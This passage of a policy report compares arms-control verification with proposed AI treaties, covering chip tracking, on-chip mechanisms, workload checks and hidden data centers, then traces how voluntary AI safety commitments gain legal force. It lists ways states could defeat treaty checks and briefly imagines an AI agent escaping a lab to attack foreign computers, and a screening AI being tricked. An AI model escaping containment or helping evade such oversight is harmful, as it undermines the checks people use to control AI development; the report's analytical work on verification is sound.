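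Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has ever used this power, not even Britain after a Russian nerve agent poisoned people in Salisbury in 2018. Russia had finished destroying its declared stocks the year before. A search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser, may reveal what its spies know, and gives the other side a reason to demand a search in return. The power may deter some cheating, but nobody can tell how much.

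Syria tested every step of this process after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. It joined after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors supervised their removal in about nine months while a civil war continued. The inspectors then found gaps in the declaration. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said the program might have used more than 100 sites, while Syria had declared fewer than 30.

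Inspectors in Syria removed most of a chemical weapons stockpile that could have killed many more people, and when the government cheated, they identified it as responsible. The response to the cheating was the weak step, because the government had a powerful ally.

Verification explains only part of the difference between the two conventions. Chemical weapons are of limited use against troops with masks and suits, and the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most American stocks in 1985, years before the treaty. As with the treaties that Downs and colleagues studied, some of the 72,000 tonnes would have been destroyed anyway. Inspectors can also weigh chemical stockpiles, whereas a germ weapons program can regrow its stock from a vial. American chemical companies supported inspections, while drug companies resisted them. Members of the chemical treaty may not sell some listed chemicals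 to countries outside it, which gives those countries a reason to join. Members also receive help with peaceful chemistry, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests offering a similar benefit by sharing safe AI applications.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and has agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its accounts of nuclear material. Iraq was a member, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main research center, at Tuwaitha, and found the declared uranium in place. Elsewhere there and at secret sites, thousands of Iraqis were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also started a crash program to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel, which it planned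 to remove between inspections. The Gulf War interrupted that plan, and inspectors with emergency powers from the Security Council then uncovered the rest of the weapons program.

The inspectors had mostly followed their rules, which gave them access to agreed points at declared sites. The IAEA could in theory demand a special inspection elsewhere, but that meant openly accusing a member.

In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement meant to close this gap. A state that accepts it declares its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, and related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can arrive with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. The protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have accepted it, but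 Brazil and Egypt have not, and Iran applied it provisionally from 2016 until February 2021. The stronger checks are therefore missing in some of the countries where other governments most want them.

Strong verification systems have a good overall record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in nuclear inspections under the Additional Protocol, in the US–Russian treaties with on-site inspections, or in the network of about 300 sensor stations that detects nuclear tests. Earlier, weaker systems had missed major violations. This evidence is limited because states made at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under the strong systems, and the record excludes any violations that went undetected.

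### Restraint without inspectors

In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take such weapons off its surface ships. He invited the Soviet Union to follow but did not make the American cuts depend on it. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. By one estimate, these presidential nuclear initiatives took as many as 17,000 weapons out of deployment without a treaty or inspections.

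Bush gave up little, because the Cold War was over in Europe and nuclear artillery shells in Germany would have exploded on an ally's soil. He was more worried about Soviet warheads scattered across republics that were about to break away, so he gained from starting quickly even if he couldn't check that the Soviets made their cuts. The lack of inspections caused problems later. American officials accused Russia of keeping weapons it had promised to eliminate, and US estimates of its short-range arsenal still range from 1,000 to 2,000 warheads.

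Governments have also limited treaties to what they can see from outside. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they resolved this by leaving underground tests, which needed intrusive checks, out of the treaty they signed that year. The treaty largely ended the fallout from their testing, but both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

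New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows what inspections can verify that satellites cannot. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. Satellites can count missile silos, but only an inspector looking at an open missile can count the warheads on it. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. American officials could then say only that Russia had probably not exceeded the warhead limit by much.

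The New START nuclear treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead. Even if both sides stay near the old limits, neither can send inspectors to confirm that the other is doing so.

### What inspectors of an AI treaty would check

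No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, but researchers have drafted some. One draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. They propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of training runs and limiting dangerous research. They treat verification as key because the parties do not trust one another.

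Inspectors would have to establish that the declared uses of chips comply with the treaty and that no large undeclared uses exist. They could use five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Readiness | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply records | New chips that never reach a declared site | Companies have sales records, but no international registry exists | Buy through front companies, or keep back chips made before the treaty |
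| Data center inspections | Missing chips, hidden rooms, broken seals | Usable now | Do the forbidden work somewhere else, or disguise it as permitted work |
| On-chip mechanisms | Which code and data a chip used | Parts exist; versions secure enough for a treaty need years of work | Break the chip's security, or plant a flaw during manufacture |
| Workload checks | Differences between a declared job and what the chips did | Mostly at the research stage | Fake the logs, or hide small jobs within the margin of error |
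| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that enough people know about | Usable now | Use a small, loyal team under close watch |

Supply records are promising because few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. In the worst case, the parties could halt production at a handful of sites. A secret factory for frontier chips would be too large to hide today.

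Governments could use export controls to practice verifying compliance with an AI treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers video inspections of data centers, which it describes as relatively established, and timed location checks, which are new. It presents them as a test of methods that a later treaty could use. The technical lessons should carry over to a treaty, but China may distrust equipment that the United States first used to keep chips from China.

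Data center inspections raise few technical problems, and Ansari rates them as deployable now. However, they require a lot of staff, and inspectors can't tell what chips were used for by counting them.

On-chip mechanisms could be the most direct way to answer that question. A chip would sign a record of the code and data it used, and special hardware would let an inspector run an agreed test without seeing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted such confidential testing with Anthropic. A treaty would need far better security, because a cheating state would own the chips and could use a national laboratory to attack them. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and a competitor's comparable technology. Hardware flaws are also expensive to fix. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

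Ansari argues that the chips do not have to be tamper-proof, because a state laboratory could open and alter one chip but could hardly alter thousands without leaving traces that inspectors would find in a random sample. He considers a flaw planted in the design or at the factory more dangerous, since every chip would have it. This is a particular problem between the United States and China, because each would have to trust chips that the other's companies designed.

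Workload checks avoid some of this by using separate equipment. Inspectors can rerun random pieces of a declared training run on their own secure computers and see whether they get roughly the same result. If a state has falsified 5% of the pieces, a random sample of 60 will include at least one false piece about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Sampling helps only if false pieces fail the test, and researchers have found ways to fake training records that pass simple tests.

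Sensors can also measure a chip's electricity use to look for work that the state did not declare. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including some of training hidden inside the ordinary running of a model. This is a more realistic test than classifying honest workloads, but one chip is still far from a building with 100,000. If measurements there were accurate to within 5%, they could miss the work of 5,000 chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster at its external link, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

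Whistleblowers can expose violations without any new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed more than 1,200 to its Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would depend on many people staying quiet. But relying on whistleblowers is risky, as the Soviet germ weapons program shows. It was far larger, and about fifteen years passed before a senior insider reached the West. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, which the Soviet scientists never had, but expect whistleblowing to become less effective as AI does more of the work and secret projects need fewer people.

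A treaty that limits research would be harder to check than one that limits training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests placing full-time auditors in high-risk organizations and having an AI system screen their code and report only whether the code breaks the rules. Inspectors would have to make sure that the screening covers all the code and that nobody has tricked the AI.

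### How large a data center could stay hidden

Most proposals concentrate on monitoring known data centers, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding unknown ones is the weakest part of verification. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One satellite-image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. A site with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and the equivalent of 100 fits in a shipping container.

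Whether this is good enough depends on the treaty's limit, and proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25, and two other proposals above 10^27. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, assuming every chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak.

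| Hidden chips | How visible without concealment | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a container | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles an ordinary building | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very hard to miss | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites and spies could therefore probably verify compliance with a limit of 10^27 but not one of 10^24, which a state could break within a year from a single container. Verification is harder still if a state deliberately hides its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger size would be difficult. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving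 about a million unaccounted for.

Cheating gets easier over time. As dangerous models come to need less compute, a treaty would have to keep lowering its compute limit toward levels too small to detect. A state could also spread training over several small sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this method can keep pace with frontier models.

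### Can AI be checked as well as nuclear weapons?

Baker argues that, after preparation, a treaty on AI training that uses large numbers of specialized chips would face only difficulties that nuclear negotiators have already managed. He assumes that engineers first develop affordable ways to inspect those chips without exposing secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so states could plausibly agree to declare their data centers. He roughly estimates that inspections would directly cost no more than states accept for nuclear safeguards. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, which is a reason to start with modest checks soon.

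Skeptics doubt the preparation can succeed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect whether an AI system will cause harm. Critics whom Hatz reviews add that software is hard to detect. Dasdan rates AI as less favorable than successful arms control on most of eight dimensions, but the ratings are qualitative and come from one author.

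Skeptics are right that inspectors cannot confirm that a state has destroyed every copy of a model. Suppose two countries agree to destroy a model that can design biological weapons. If the model has a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, it takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Each country can delete its files while inspectors watch, but inspectors cannot search a whole country for a drive. A treaty could not reliably stop a small team from keeping a copy, but it could still limit how widely a state uses the model, since running millions of copies takes many chips.

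Military secrecy is more manageable. New START inspectors counted covered warheads, so they learned the number without seeing the design. Hardware that reports only whether a workload passed a test would protect AI secrets in the same way, but nobody has yet built a version that two rival militaries would trust. A military data center would also hold more secrets than a missile, including its owner's plans.

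Baker is therefore probably right about very large training runs, and the skeptics are probably right about possession of a model and most military uses. Even for training runs, work on the checks is at an early stage. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that states could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that if this work starts only after a catastrophe, there may be no time to finish it. Chinese and Western researchers have begun some of it together. Their joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), calls for developing the methods in a way that both sides can trust.

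Better technology would not make a one-sided treaty acceptable. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan largely because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Chinese government could see a freeze on AI training in much the same way while American companies are ahead.

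### Agreements that can do without inspectors

Some agreements need no inspection because nobody gains by secretly breaking them. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. If an AI agent escapes from a laboratory and attacks foreign computers, the home government has a strong reason to explain that it did not intend the attack, and the other side will notice if nobody answers. A state might still keep quiet about an escape it thinks foreigners will not trace, so the channel is better for preventing panic than for discovering accidents.

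Foreigners can check other promises for themselves. If China promised that its companies would put certain safeguards in models that anyone can download, American testers could check without asking permission, much as they tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. Satellites could help enforce a limit on the largest data centers. Like the 1963 test ban, such an agreement would leave out part of the problem, in this case models that a government keeps to itself.

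Some promises to keep humans in control of military decisions need checks more than others. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No inspector could confirm this, but leaders have little wish to hand that decision to a machine, so each side mostly agreed to do what it already wants. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), Trump and Xi Jinping extended the idea two years later to major military decisions in general, without explaining how it would work. That promise is harder to keep without checks, because a drone that picks its own targets can react faster than one that waits for an operator, and the two look identical from the outside.

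## How voluntary rules become binding, and what is lost or gained

Some voluntary promises later gain legal force. A legislature may copy them, a regulator may reward companies that keep them, or a prosecutor may treat them as claims that must be true. Legal force makes a promise harder to abandon, but it can make companies and governments more careful about what they promise.

### Laws that copy what companies already do

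Leading AI companies had been voluntarily publishing safety frameworks for about two years when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit in February 2025, Wildeford called such pledges a better starting point than people might think, but said stronger measures would soon be necessary.

A large developer must now publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and handles risks from its own internal use of models. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027.

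Large developers can therefore no longer decline to publish, as several Seoul signatories did. If a company interprets an ambiguous clause in its own favor, as OpenAI did in February 2026, California's attorney general can at least sue afterwards.

But SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment that same month, because the law lets a company change its framework if it explains why. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it. Both states ended up requiring practices that most leading companies already followed.

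Requiring companies to follow their frameworks also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones. A court could easily enforce xAI's rule against releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test, but would find it almost impossible to enforce a promise to "consider honesty before release". A regulator could counter this by specifying the minimum a framework must contain, which neither state has done in much detail.

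### A code that makes compliance easier

The EU uses a voluntary code to supply details that a binding law leaves out. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks but specifies little about how. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

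A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act still binds Meta, which has to prove compliance in some other way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains what that involves:

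- The company reports its own safety measures to the EU's AI Office.
- It is expected to explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one.
- It may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials know less about what it is doing.

For companies that sign the EU code of practice, the Commission focuses on whether they follow it. Signatories can also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it then has a harder time proving compliance, so leaving has greater drawbacks than it did under the White House commitments.

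This arrangement handles changing technology fairly well. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, and updating it doesn't require amending the Act. But companies have to agree to each new version and can decline to sign one they find too demanding, so the drafters have a reason to keep the leading developers happy.

### Promises that consumer law can enforce

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, even about a promise it made voluntarily. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a post by the law firm Kelley Drye, applied this to the White House commitments of July 2023. The FTC had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow two voluntary programs for handling Europeans' data. The FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer,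 so cautious wording is not a complete defense.

The same reasoning could apply to the September 2026 accord, which has no enforcement of its own. To act against a signatory that advertised the accord to customers but never hired an outside auditor, the FTC would have to show that the claim was misleading and that it mattered to the people who relied on it. The first would be easy to show, but the second would be harder because few people choose a chatbot for its audit arrangements, although a hospital or a bank might.

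The FTC's interest became public one day after companies signed the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began over the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes 50 pages of demands to each company, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

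On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". These investigations have not yet shown that consumer law can enforce a safety pledge.

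Even a successful case might have little financial effect. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, and the company faces fines if it violates that order. Deception law also favors companies that promise nothing. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) finds that the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do and concentrates on false claims about them. For example, it acted against Workado for exaggerating the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text. The FTC can also challenge "unfair" practices without a broken promise, but it has to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

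### A treaty built on a voluntary procedure

In the 1980s, companies could export pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries with few specialists to assess them. Two UN bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme, introduced a voluntary remedy in 1989, called prior informed consent:

1. A government that banned or severely restricted a chemical for health or environmental reasons notified the UN bodies.
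2. They sent the other participating governments a summary of the evidence.
3. Each government replied that it would accept imports of the chemical, refuse them or accept them on conditions.
4. Exporting countries were supposed to make their companies respect the answer.

The fourth step was voluntary for exporting countries until the Rotterdam Convention, which governments adopted in 1998, made it a legal duty. Governments negotiated the treaty in about two years, partly because roughly 150 countries had already used the procedure and knew what needed fixing. They kept a voluntary version running until the treaty took effect in 2004.

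Making the procedure binding made it harder to list a chemical. Under the voluntary procedure, a new ban in one country could be enough to put a chemical forward, and exporters had no formal veto. The treaty requires bans in two regions, followed by a consensus of all the parties. A few countries, including Russia and Kazakhstan, have used the consensus rule since 2006 to keep chrysotile asbestos off the list, although the treaty's scientific committee recommended listing it. Listing would only require exporters to get consent, not ban the trade. Countries that stood to lose sales insisted on a say in what was listed once the list had legal consequences.

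### How governments saved the ozone layer

The ozone treaty of 1987 is probably the most successful example of a soft arrangement becoming a strict one. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks most ultraviolet light. American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and the manufacturer S.C. Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway imposed restrictions too, and the European Community decided in 1980 to cut aerosol use by 30%.

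These measures reduced one use and did not limit the others. Suppose half of all CFCs go into spray cans, and that use falls by 90%. If the other uses grow by 7% a year, the total is back at its old level in under ten years. Something similar happened with the two main CFCs, whose reported production fell by about a quarter after 1974 but was almost back at its peak by 1987.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments already had a forum and a negotiating process, and in September 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. The protocol froze the use of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then required a 20% cut from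 1993 and a 50% cut from 1998.

The protocol's designers had to deal with several distinct problems:

| Problem | Feature of the protocol |
|---|---|
| A country could stay out and take over the business of those that joined | Members stop trading in CFCs with countries outside |
| A few small countries could hold up the treaty | It took effect once 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified |
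| The science kept changing | Members can tighten existing limits without a new ratification |
| Poorer countries could not afford to switch | Ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to cover the added cost |
| Industry had little reason to develop replacements | Fixed dates for the cuts, years in advance |

The Montreal Protocol's trade measures changed governments' incentives to join. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them and to refuse products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the ban by proving that it met the limits. These measures would have had little effect with few members, but once most of a country's customers had joined, staying out cost it more than complying. Each new member therefore gave the remaining countries a stronger reason to join. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and electronics,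 joined in 1992.

Members can adjust the limits by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the change binds everyone after about six months. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment that each country has to ratify.

The largest poor countries joined in return for funding. China and India planned to give hundreds of millions of people refrigerators and saw no reason to pay extra for a problem that richer countries had caused. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

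Skeptics are partly right to attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to substitutes for CFCs, but the expectation of a binding rule made those substitutes worth developing. They were not ready when the protocol was signed in 1987. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely and the alternatives would have cost more. It resumed the work in 1986 and came out in favor of international limits that year. Some electronics companies later found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning.

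The cuts were also unusually worthwhile for the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that they would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. A government in that position has good reason to make the cuts on its own, so it needs a treaty mainly to get other countries to join.

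Members have since cut their use of the listed chemicals by about 99%, and every UN member state has ratified. In 2022 scientists advising the members projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Downs and colleagues' objection that much of the early reduction came before ratification applies better to the original 50% target than to the full phase-out, which covered uses where CFCs were still profitable. Cheating has been rare and hard to hide, because anyone can measure the gases in the air. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after they published their findings.

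Several of these features could work for AI. A treaty could let its members adjust a compute threshold by vote, and restrictions on chip trade could serve as the trade measure. The comparison is weak on substitutes, because DuPont could sell another coolant to the same customers, but a developer that forgoes a more capable model has nothing comparable to sell instead. Nobody has shown, either, that a government would gain by restraining only its own AI companies.

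### What binding early can cost

A binding rule locks in whatever measure its drafters chose. The Montreal Protocol regulated chemicals by their damage to ozone, so hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it, looked like ideal replacements. But one common HFC warms the climate more than 1,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses this case to show how treaties with separate mandates can work against each other. Members agreed to reduce HFCs only in 2016, in the Kigali Amendment. The mistake did limited harm because the CFCs that HFCs replaced warmed the climate even more.

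Amending a treaty gets slower as more countries join. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. The round that began in 1986 had 125 participants and took 91 months to cut them by 38%. In *International law and advanced AI*, the legal researcher Baker (2024, not the Baker of the nuclear verification study) notes that governments took more than ten years from the first UN discussions of nuclear supervision to agree on a statute for the IAEA. AI developers would release many generations of models in that time.

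Domestic laws can be premature too. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The legislature postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect but after companies had spent two years preparing for it.

Early rules can also protect the companies that helped shape them. In 1975 the SEC began to set brokers' capital requirements partly by the grades of "nationally recognized" credit rating agencies. It admitted few newcomers, and by the end of 2002, after mergers, only three agencies were left. Investors had to care about these agencies' ratings whether or not they trusted them. Before the 2008 crisis, the same agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. An AI law that named today's evaluators or tests could protect them in the same way. Cihon and colleagues add that a single powerful body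 gives lobbyists one target, although they concede that only the richest players can afford to lobby many bodies.

Strict rules also deter countries from joining. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) argues that non-binding agreements attract more participants because breaking them carries no built-in penalty. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers all 194 of its members, while the Council of Europe's AI treaty has a single ratification. The UNESCO text commits members to so little, though, that its reach is a poor measure of success. Starting small can work if others have a reason to follow, as it did for the ozone treaty, which began with 24 countries. Baker also cites a 1990 chemical weapons agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union pledged to work toward a global ban. That agreement never took effect, but the global ban opened for signature three years later.

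### What waiting can cost

American privacy law shows how a voluntary scheme can take the place of legislation. In 1999 the FTC advised Congress to let websites regulate themselves. A year later it surveyed a random sample of websites, found that only 20% even partly met all four of its basic privacy standards, and asked Congress for a law. By then the industry could point to new voluntary programs, and in 2001 a new FTC chairman withdrew the request. Congress still has not passed a general privacy law, and the companies that would have to comply with one are far larger and better at lobbying than they were in 2000.

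The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a similar appeal for its members, who could cite it as proof that they needed no new rules. AI companies could use the September accord in the same way. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, suggests that the June 2026 order on early access could become a foundation for firmer federal oversight. The Rotterdam case partly supports this view, though UN bodies ran its voluntary procedure and kept the records, whereas the accord leaves each company to keep its own.

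Promises also weaken while legislators wait, as the leading AI companies' pledges to pause did. Gallagher relays an argument that this was predictable, because the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. If that is right, a promise is easiest to turn into law soon after companies make it, while keeping it still demands little of them. A legislature would have met less resistance enacting the pledges to pause in 2024 than it would now, but the law would have included some thresholds that nobody could measure well.

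Some harm continues after a rule becomes binding. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so part of today's ozone loss over Antarctica comes from gas that companies released while governments still relied on voluntary cuts. Similarly, a law passed after an AI model has been copied cannot recall the copies.

### How governments undo or block binding rules

Executive orders are the easiest binding rules to undo. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI reporting in January 2025, and days later he told agencies to reverse any actions they had taken under it that conflicted with his policy. The reversal extended beyond AI reporting. DiResta describes how the FTC reopened a settlement with Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The settlement had barred Rytr from offering a review-writing service. In December 2025 the FTC set it aside, partly on the grounds that it burdened innovation.

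That month Trump also signed an order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. As Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out, the order does not itself invalidate any state law, because only Congress or a court can do that.

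The order's clearest effect so far has been in Colorado. According to a timeline from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on April 9, 2026, the Justice Department joined the case on April 24, and three days later the court suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement that dropped the original law's duty of care and risk management requirements and relies mostly on disclosure. The court never ruled on the original law's validity. Colorado officials had already been working on a narrower version for months, so the lawsuit was probably not the only cause of the change.

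In July, the FTC opened a second challenge to state AI laws with a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the statement treats a law like Colorado's as overridden wherever it conflicts with federal rules. The theory is that a company may be deceiving users if it changes its model's answers to satisfy a state without telling them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) notes that no court has tested this theory. The International Center for Law & Economics doubts it would succeed, since companies can generally obey both a state AI law and the FTC Act, for instance by telling users about the change.

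The federal campaign has not stopped states from legislating. Illinois passed its audit law seven months after the order, and the California and New York laws on safety frameworks still stand. But a state that passes a strict law now risks a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money, so legislators may weaken bills before voting on them.

Congress could override state laws outright, but it has been reluctant. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them from a budget bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The current proposals are narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states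 from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

In November Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, which would override only state rules weaker than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were ten days, a state could then require a report within three, which a ceiling would prohibit. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the floor's chances there, but companies that want one national rule would gain much less from a floor than from a ceiling.

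Treaties more often fail because governments never ratify them. The United States signed the Rotterdam Convention in 1998 and still has not ratified it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear test explosions cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, do not currently have a ratification in place. Its drafters wanted every country with nuclear technology to join from the start, which gave each of those countries a veto. The ozone treaty needed only 11 countries that together held enough of the market, and it took effect within 16 months.
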